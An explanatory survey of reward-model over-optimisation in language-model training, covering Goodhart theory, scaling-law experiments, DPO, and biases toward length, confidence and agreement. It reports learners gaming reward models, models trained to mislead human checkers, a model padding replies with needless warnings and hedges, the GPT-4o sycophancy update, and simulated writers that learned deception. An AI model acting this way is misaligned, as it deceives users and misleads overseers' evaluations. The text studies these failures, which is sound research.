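Freezing the labeller is a simpler option. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a model that learns mathematics by treating its own most common answer to each problem as correct. Its labels change as the model changes, and training increasingly rewards agreement even when the shared answer is wrong, which can end in collapse. When the researchers instead computed all the labels in advance with the original model, training was much more stable and accuracy was about the same.

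Some human labels can also be used to correct a machine's labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) combines human preferences on 1%, 5% or 10% of its training pairs with a teacher model's preferences on the rest. The main experiments flip between 5% and 20% of the teacher's labels at random, and another uses a real teacher that disagrees with people mostly about style. Random errors are less harmful. If people prefer a reply 73% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the labels still favour that reply 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 64% of the time. Errors about style all push in the same direction, so more labels from the same teacher do not average them out.

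### From easy problems to hard ones

People may be able to judge easy problems but not hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model could extend their judgement to the hard ones, using competition mathematics problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. The learner had solutions and labels for problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

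The reward model learned from the easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, then scored solutions to the hard ones. Sun and colleagues expected this to generalise better than training the learner to imitate easy solutions, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Leike and colleagues had also assumed in 2018 that checking is often easier.

The reward model was useful for choosing among many solutions, especially on the hard problems. It worked best with weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so a single overrated solution has less influence. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.5 each, while one gives 15 and scores 0.9. Best-of-n takes the highest-scoring solution and selects 15, but weighted voting selects 12, by 1.5 to 0.9.

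The results were weaker when the reward model trained the learner. Each learner below had 7 billion parameters and first imitated easy solutions from either the PRM800K or the MetaMath dataset.

| Training after imitation | Easy, PRM800K | Hard, PRM800K | Easy, MetaMath | Hard, MetaMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy questions, final answers checked | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
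| PPO on all questions, with the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The best MetaMath learner solved 34.0% of all test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier system trained on every level, but most of its improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the full method raised the number solved from 32 to 39 with PRM800K and from 39 to 42 with MetaMath. In each case, it solved only two more hard problems than PPO on easy questions without the reward model, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

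Training on hard questions could also lower accuracy. On MetaMath, repeated rounds of DPO reached 16.0% on hard problems when the training questions were easy, but 10.7% when they included hard ones. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 separate problems from all five levels. They therefore used answers to hard problems, although the model never trained on them. This check would not be possible for problems that nobody can solve.

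A test on programming problems gave some evidence that selection with a reward model also works outside mathematics. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems solved 18 of 300 interview-level problems with its single most likely answer. It solved 32 when a reward model trained on the same introductory problems chose among 16 attempts. On 100 competition problems, it solved one with the first method and three with the second.

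### Step checkers without human labels

Labelling individual steps is expensive even for easy problems. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a step checker without step labels or correct final answers. They relied on what a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already learned about mathematics.

The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and measures the probability the language model assigns to each sign. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the probabilities of a plus are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6.

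```
first error at step 1:   0.1                 = 0.10
first error at step 2:   0.9 × 0.7           = 0.63
first error at step 3:   0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4     = 0.11
no error:                0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6     = 0.16
```

The second step probably contains the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues improved these judgements by placing several marked solutions in one input, so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones. The step checker was a trainable version of the same language model. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing error positions that made the whole set of marks probable. Marking every solution the same way could produce a spuriously high score, so they had to add a correction.

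On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the new model averaged 48.4 across four sets of problems, compared with 37.2 for the original language model judging each solution separately. A much larger model trained on step labels, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* used for comparison, scored 78.3. When choosing the best of eight answers, the new model averaged 60.1% accuracy, about the same as the 60.0% of a model of the same design trained on human step labels. But eight other supervised models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguished good step checkers from mediocre ones.

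Gadetsky and colleagues then used the step checkers as the reward for training three learners. With the supervised checker, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed into reward hacking in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unsupervised checker, it finished training and scored 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% after training on checked final answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also finished training with the unsupervised checker, and averaged about four points higher across three tests than it did with checked answers. Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both step checkers.

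Human labels thus made the reward model more vulnerable in this experiment, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The training problems were familiar in kind, since the step checker's solutions and the learner's questions were both competition mathematics. The main difficulty was the learner's changing output. The two step checkers had given similar results when choosing among eight existing answers, but those results did not predict how much the checkers would differ in vulnerability.

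### A reward model in a full training recipe

*Rufus-Air*, published by Amazon researchers in September 2026, describes how these problems affected the training of a model with 106 billion parameters. Training had eight stages, and only the last used a learned reward model. The earlier stages relied mostly on rewards that are harder to exploit, such as tests that run the learner's code. As with DeepSeek's R1, this limits the opportunity for reward hacking. The last stage can still damage skills learned earlier, because it changes the same weights.

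The researchers bought no new labels. They considered prompts from three public preference datasets and first scored the existing replies with the Qwen-based Skywork V2 reward model from the benchmark table. On average, preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones by 6.65 points on HelpSteer3, the widest gap of the three datasets, and by 4.18 on HH-RLHF, the narrowest.

Training reversed that order. On HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward model scored the learner's own replies inconsistently, the reward rose slowly, and the learner became worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The team also rejected prompts with complex instructions or tool use, because the reward model could not reliably check whether a reply met all the requirements. The reward model's score of 50.0 on precise instructions in RewardBench 2 also suggests this weakness.

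The final run used a filtered set of HH-RLHF prompts. Using the unfiltered set had made the model worse at coding and following instructions. The filter removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate replies, leaving 75,815 of the original 112,052.

Every five steps, the researchers checked the average score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a separate set of difficult questions. The same reward model produced these scores, so the check could show whether the learner's gains carried over to new prompts, but not whether the reward model scored the replies accurately. If the learner had learned to produce a kind of reply that the reward model overrated everywhere, both the training and held-out scores would have risen, so over-optimisation has to be measured against a separate standard.

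For the final evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 compared the learner's replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. During the last stage, the learner's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the other monitored benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. Because a different model judged the replies this time, the evidence for these gains does not come from the Skywork scores alone, but neither check used human judges.

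## How true quality falls while the score rises

Training against a reward model selects for replies with high scores. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the favoured replies tend to be both better and more overrated than average. This can happen even if the reward model gives a reply the same score every time, as long as its errors differ from one reply to another.

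Suppose quality and error vary independently across replies, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much quality to expect behind a given score:

```
expected quality = score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )
```

They call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. If quality and error vary equally, half of any high score is error. The highest-scoring of 100 replies then has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8, in standard deviations of quality. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7. Quality keeps rising, but only half as much as the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is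 the same for every reply does no harm.

Quality falls when the highest scores belong to bad replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible replies, which the reference policy gives with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. Only the third reply has that feature, at a strength of 1, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The worst reply scores highest, but it is so rare that the score still has a correlation of 0.82 with quality across the reference policy's output. The table applies the formula for the optimal policy with a progressively weaker KL penalty β.

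| β | KL divergence, in nats | Probability of the worst reply | Average score | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the second reply to the first, which improves quality. Once the second reply is almost gone, the score can rise further only if the learner gives the third reply more often. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it reward hacking only when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy brings the true reward below the base policy's. By that definition, the learner is hacking the reward at β = 0.02 but not at 0.05, where its replies are worse than at 0.1 but still better than before training.

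How well a KL penalty works also depends on how rare the largest errors are. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a trillion of the base model's replies by a million points. A learner that gives such a reply once in every thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 1,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, so the penalty hardly restrains it, yet 99.9% of its replies are no better than before. If errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 500 million nats. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare quickly, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true reward as the KL penalty weakens. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores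 with no more true reward than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about the extreme case, but the three replies show that true reward can fall without any enormous errors.

### Why nearly every proxy can be hacked

A reward model might leave out some of what people want and still never score a worse policy above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigated when this is possible. They call a proxy reward *hackable* if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward.

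Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same set of rooms. No set of rooms then earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another.

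This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. On average, it earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true reward. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 on both, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. Language models also normally choose their words at random, so their situation is more like this one.

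Skalse and colleagues proved that when all such random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. The argument is simplest for a learner that can pick one policy at random and then stick to it. If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions produces every reward value in between. Suppose a third policy has the same true reward as a mixture with 40% of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as a mixture with 60%. A 50% mixture then has more true reward than the third policy and less proxy reward, which makes the proxy hackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

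According to Skalse's own summary of *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the theorem also covers the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, so staying near the starting point doesn't avoid it. Unhackable proxies do exist for any finite list of policies, but Skalse considers this unlikely to help in practice, since those proxies can be tiny alterations of the true reward.

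A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, though. A proxy counts as hackable if switching from one policy to another could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to make that switch. The definition also covers cases where the proxy underrates excellent behaviour, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change, which are no cause for concern. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict". They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. The theorem cannot predict whether or how soon true reward will fall for a particular reward model, so experiments are needed to find out.

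### The measurements of 2022

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before Gao and colleagues measured it systematically, and later work still uses their results as the baseline. Measuring small changes in true reward with human judges would have taken too many labels, so the team used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward.

The learner, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on demonstrations, generated pairs of replies, and the gold model's scores determined which reply in each pair was better. The researchers held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. In most experiments they then optimised a learner with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and measured the true reward with the gold model. They shifted the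 scores so that the learner averaged zero before optimisation.

As the learner moved away from the reference policy, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold curves had simple formulas when Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The paper's fitted constants α and β are written here as a and b because β already stands for the KL penalty.

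```
Best-of-n:                gold score = d · ( a − b·d )
Reinforcement learning:   gold score = d · ( a − b·ln d )
```

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b. (A chart caption in the paper mislabels a/2b, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b times that distance.

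With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples per prompt. It returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take around 200 billion samples per prompt. Under reinforcement learning, with invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at 55 nats. Reinforcement learning can reach such distances without drawing that many samples per prompt, because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

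Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

They interpret a and b through two kinds of error. Regressional Goodhart makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so it affects a. The fall in the gold score, which b controls, probably comes mainly from *extremal Goodhart*. This happens when the learner produces replies unlike those in the reward model's training data and the link between score and quality weakens. For example, longer answers may be consistently better in the training data but stop being better past some length that no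 answer in the data reached.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before true quality fell. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as size increased. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in true quality from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold score, once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted held-out comparisons little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. The constants a and b showed no clear pattern as the amount of data changed.

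Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. The idea doesn't seem to hold for every kind of reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in writing before they judge. On validation tests, these consistently beat versions that answer immediately, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when a learner trains against them.

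Learner size had little effect on over-optimisation. A learner with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, so the result may not hold for much larger learners.

Surprisingly, when Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, the learner reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the learner stop moving sooner, at a point on the same gold curve, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have produced the same gold score. They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update was also restraining the learner in every run.

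KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because some changes to a policy increase it without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably. For the same amount of optimisation, PPO produced far more divergence than best-of-n, and its gold score peaked at a higher divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

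### How far the 2022 curves apply

A riddle in the paper's appendix, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water, shows how noisy these averages are and how imperfect the gold model is. With n = 10, the proxy picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picks an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picks one about a pothole, which the gold model scores at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. A proxy that matched the gold model exactly would therefore still sometimes disagree with people.

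Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. The proxy and gold models also share the GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The researchers did not think their learners could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and warned that the formulas may fail for learners that can. Current learners are far more capable, so the 2022 constants are not a guide to when to stop a run today.

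The true reward doesn't always rise first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025 for methods that select among replies when the model is used: steady improvement, hacking, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an apparently immediate decline in a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The size of that early drop is uncertain because the test had so few questions, but a larger test after the full run found that 141 of 320 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007 nats. GRPO normally averages its KL estimate over tokens, so this figure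 is probably not comparable with Gao's, which covers whole replies.

Training a new reward model on fresh labels from time to time should help in theory. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k if a and b stay constant and the distances add up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that later research on repeated RLHF found that this does slow over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink from round to round.

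### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the learner to exploit. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. On 256 held-out posts, they measured how often GPT-4 judged the learner's summary better than the one in the dataset.

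For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as weaker penalties let the learner drift further. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model drifted furthest and over-optimised almost immediately. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with another learner, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

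The loss function made some difference. The methods apply different losses to x, the gap between the implicit scores of the preferred and rejected replies:

```
DPO:    −ln σ(x)            keeps falling as x grows
SLiC:   max( 0, 1 − x )     reaches zero at x = 1 and stays there
IPO:    ( x − 1 )²          is lowest at x = 1 and rises again beyond it
```

IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. This may be because only IPO penalises the learner for overshooting the target gap.

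Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But Gao's best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports the general shape of the curve more than either formula.

DPO avoids one problem by removing the reward model, since it never needs a score for a reply that nobody has compared. But its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies in each pair change relative to each other, so it leaves all other replies unconstrained. Suppose half the judges prefer reply A to reply B and half prefer B to A. The loss is then lowest when the learner's probabilities for A and B have changed by the same factor. If they began equal, the loss is the same whether the learner gives each of them 50%, or gives each 5% and puts the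 other 90% on a reply that no judge ever saw.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this idea with a small network that chose sequences of actions and had only one comparison to learn from. All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data, although the DPO results varied a lot between runs. With the real summarisation models, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit scores had little relationship to the win rate, so a developer who watched only those numbers would not have noticed the decline.

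### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their rule, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. Beyond a certain point, increasing either optimisation or data therefore achieves nothing unless the other also increases.

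Their model treats the true rewards of all possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each reply relevant with probability p, so a larger p means that comparisons from one prompt are more useful for others. Whatever method a developer uses to learn from the comparisons, the gain cannot exceed this limit:

```
gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )
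```

The limit from K follows from a general inequality between two probability distributions. For any quantity f,

```
average of f under the new policy
   ≤  KL(new ‖ old) + ln( average of exp(f) under the old policy )
```

The old policy picks replies without knowing their rewards, so its average gain is zero. Let f be the reward's distance above the mean, multiplied by some positive number t. For normally distributed rewards, the last term is then at most t²σ²/2, and dividing everything by t gives

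```
gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2
```

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M depends on how many replies the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and contain no information about the rest, so choosing an uncompared reply brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2pM of the compared replies are relevant to a given prompt, and the learner can do no better than pick the best of these. The expected maximum of that many normal draws, with zero as a fallback, is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

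To show that a learner can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) replies and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 replies completely. For a new prompt, the learner randomly draws up to exp(K) relevant replies from the ranked set and picks the highest-ranked one, which keeps the divergence within K. The number of ranked replies grows with √M instead of M, which halves the logarithm, so the guaranteed gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit when K and M are both large. The result keeps the same form with noisy labels, because a reply's share of wins accurately indicates its rank once it has been compared enough times.

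Extra data raises the data limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1, the limit is σ√(2 ln 1,201) = 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and σ√(2 ln 600,001) = 5.16σ for 300,000. Having 500 times as much data raises this upper bound by only 37%. By the same formula, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

### Testing the rule

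Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold standard. They used it to label 300 pairs of replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, optimised against each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any amount of optimisation.

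They optimised either by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, or by reweighting the sampled replies by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They fitted a straight line between the peak gold score and each of four functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation the line explains, for some of the tests.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
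| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten tests, the predicted form had an R² of 0.970 to 0.992 with exact labels and 0.947 to 0.963 with noisy ones, where a third of the labels differed from the gold ranking. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less well between √(ln M) and ln M, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons the graph of one against the other departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its range. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. With exact labels, √(ln M) fitted better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin.

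The straight-line fit leaves the starting level and slope free, so it tests the shape of the rule but not the size of the gain. Best-of-8,192 reaches only about 8 nats. If p were 1, then from about 1,500 comparisons onwards the upper bound would depend on that limit rather than on the amount of data. The peak kept improving well beyond 1,500 comparisons, which is consistent with the theory only if p is much smaller or real proxies fall far short of the bound. The researchers also added data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

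The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy gives each reply its expected true reward given the data, so optimising harder would never lower the true reward on average. A trained reward model doesn't guarantee this. The tests record only the highest point of each curve, so they don't show what happened afterwards.

The 2022 and 2026 experiments both used a gold model in place of the human judges a real project would have. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy, so their tests do not cover the new kinds of reply that reinforcement learning can produce. They list tests with human preferences and trained policies as future work.

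## What learners exploit in a reward model

Curves of proxy and gold scores show when quality starts to fall, but not what the learner has begun to write. That depends on the source of the reward model's error. The reward model may have learned the wrong rule from sound judgements, for instance that long replies are good. It may have reproduced mistakes in the human judgements it was trained on. Or the learner's outputs may have become so unlike the reward model's training data that their scores are close to arbitrary.

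One way to find the source of the error is to show the highest-scoring replies to the kind of people who supplied the labels. If they dislike the replies, the reward model failed to learn their judgement. If they like replies that a careful expert finds false or empty, the model learned their mistakes, and more labels from the same people would reinforce those mistakes.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits differently, by what the learner manipulates: surface features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the files and tools of the task. It counts both verbosity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as surface features. But if judges like to be agreed with, a reward model that copies their judgement perfectly will still reward agreement. The same can be true of length, so the boundary isn't sharp.

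### Length, layout and tone

A bias too small to notice in a test of the reward model can still dominate training. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points for every word. If two equally good replies differ by 50 words, the longer one scores 0.1 points higher, which raises the predicted preference for it from 50% to 52.5%. If the learner lengthens its replies from 200 words to 700 without improving them, it gains 1 point, which corresponds to a 73% predicted preference over its old replies.

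Real biases can be much larger. On RM-Bench, the Gemma-based Skywork reward model was 47 percentage points less accurate when the worse reply had the more elaborate style than when the better reply did.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the reward their learners gained during RLHF came from writing longer replies. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the apparent improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They measured this improvement using a language model as judge, so some of it may reflect a bias towards longer replies that the judge shared with the reward models.

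A confident tone can also mislead a reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) attached statements of high or low confidence to otherwise identical answers. Reward models tended to score the confident version higher, whether or not the answer was good. Lambert's list of typical results of over-optimisation includes long replies that sound confident but are no more helpful.

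A reward that favours caution can teach a model to hedge too much. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), this happened in February 2026 while Anthropic was training its model Mythos Preview. The model had learned that warnings and qualifications raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty, so it added many of them. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

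A spurious habit can also outlast the reward that produced it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case OpenAI disclosed in April. Some OpenAI models had learned to mention creatures such as goblins, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune newer models, several of which became fixated on creatures. Correcting the reward alone would not have removed mentions of creatures from the fine-tuning data.

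### Judges who reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. A user stated a common misconception, and the reward model scored two replies, one that agreed and one that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. People sometimes preferred the agreeing reply too, particularly when the misconception was hard to spot, so the reward model's bias reflected, at least in part, a real weakness in human judgement.

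A learner can also exploit judges' limited ability to check its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

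### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert gives the example of the model congratulating a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

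The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. Users had not rated the replies that the model wrote during training, so this signal presumably came from a reward model fitted to earlier ratings, although OpenAI does not describe one. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

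Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and that each of two changes shifts the total 0.3 points towards flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.2 with either change alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.1 with both, so reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery.

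OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions. The test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI favoured the positive results over their impressions and launched the update.

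By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement. It attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

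OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. Its explanation of the sycophancy is its own early assessment, and it has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed. The company also saw cases where user memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

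### Competing for an audience

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University simulated competition for an audience's approval in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Two open 8-billion-parameter language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts about news stories. Another language model played an audience of people with different backgrounds and chose between competing texts.

El and Zou trained the writers in two ways. One was to fine-tune them on the texts that the audience preferred, which is close to best-of-n fine-tuning with an audience in place of the reward model. The other also trained them to predict the audience's comments. They then used automated checks to look for false or harmful content. The main results were:

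| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The writers were instructed to stay truthful, but their reward depended only on winning. The increases are relative, so they don't show how common false claims became. An increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from 1% to 2.9% or from 20% to 58%.

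The experiment shows that training can increase falsehood even when nobody prefers it. If invented details make a pitch slightly more attractive and the audience doesn't check them, fine-tuning on the winning pitches is enough to make such details more common. No real people took part, so the experiment can't show how a human audience would respond.

### Outputs beyond the training data

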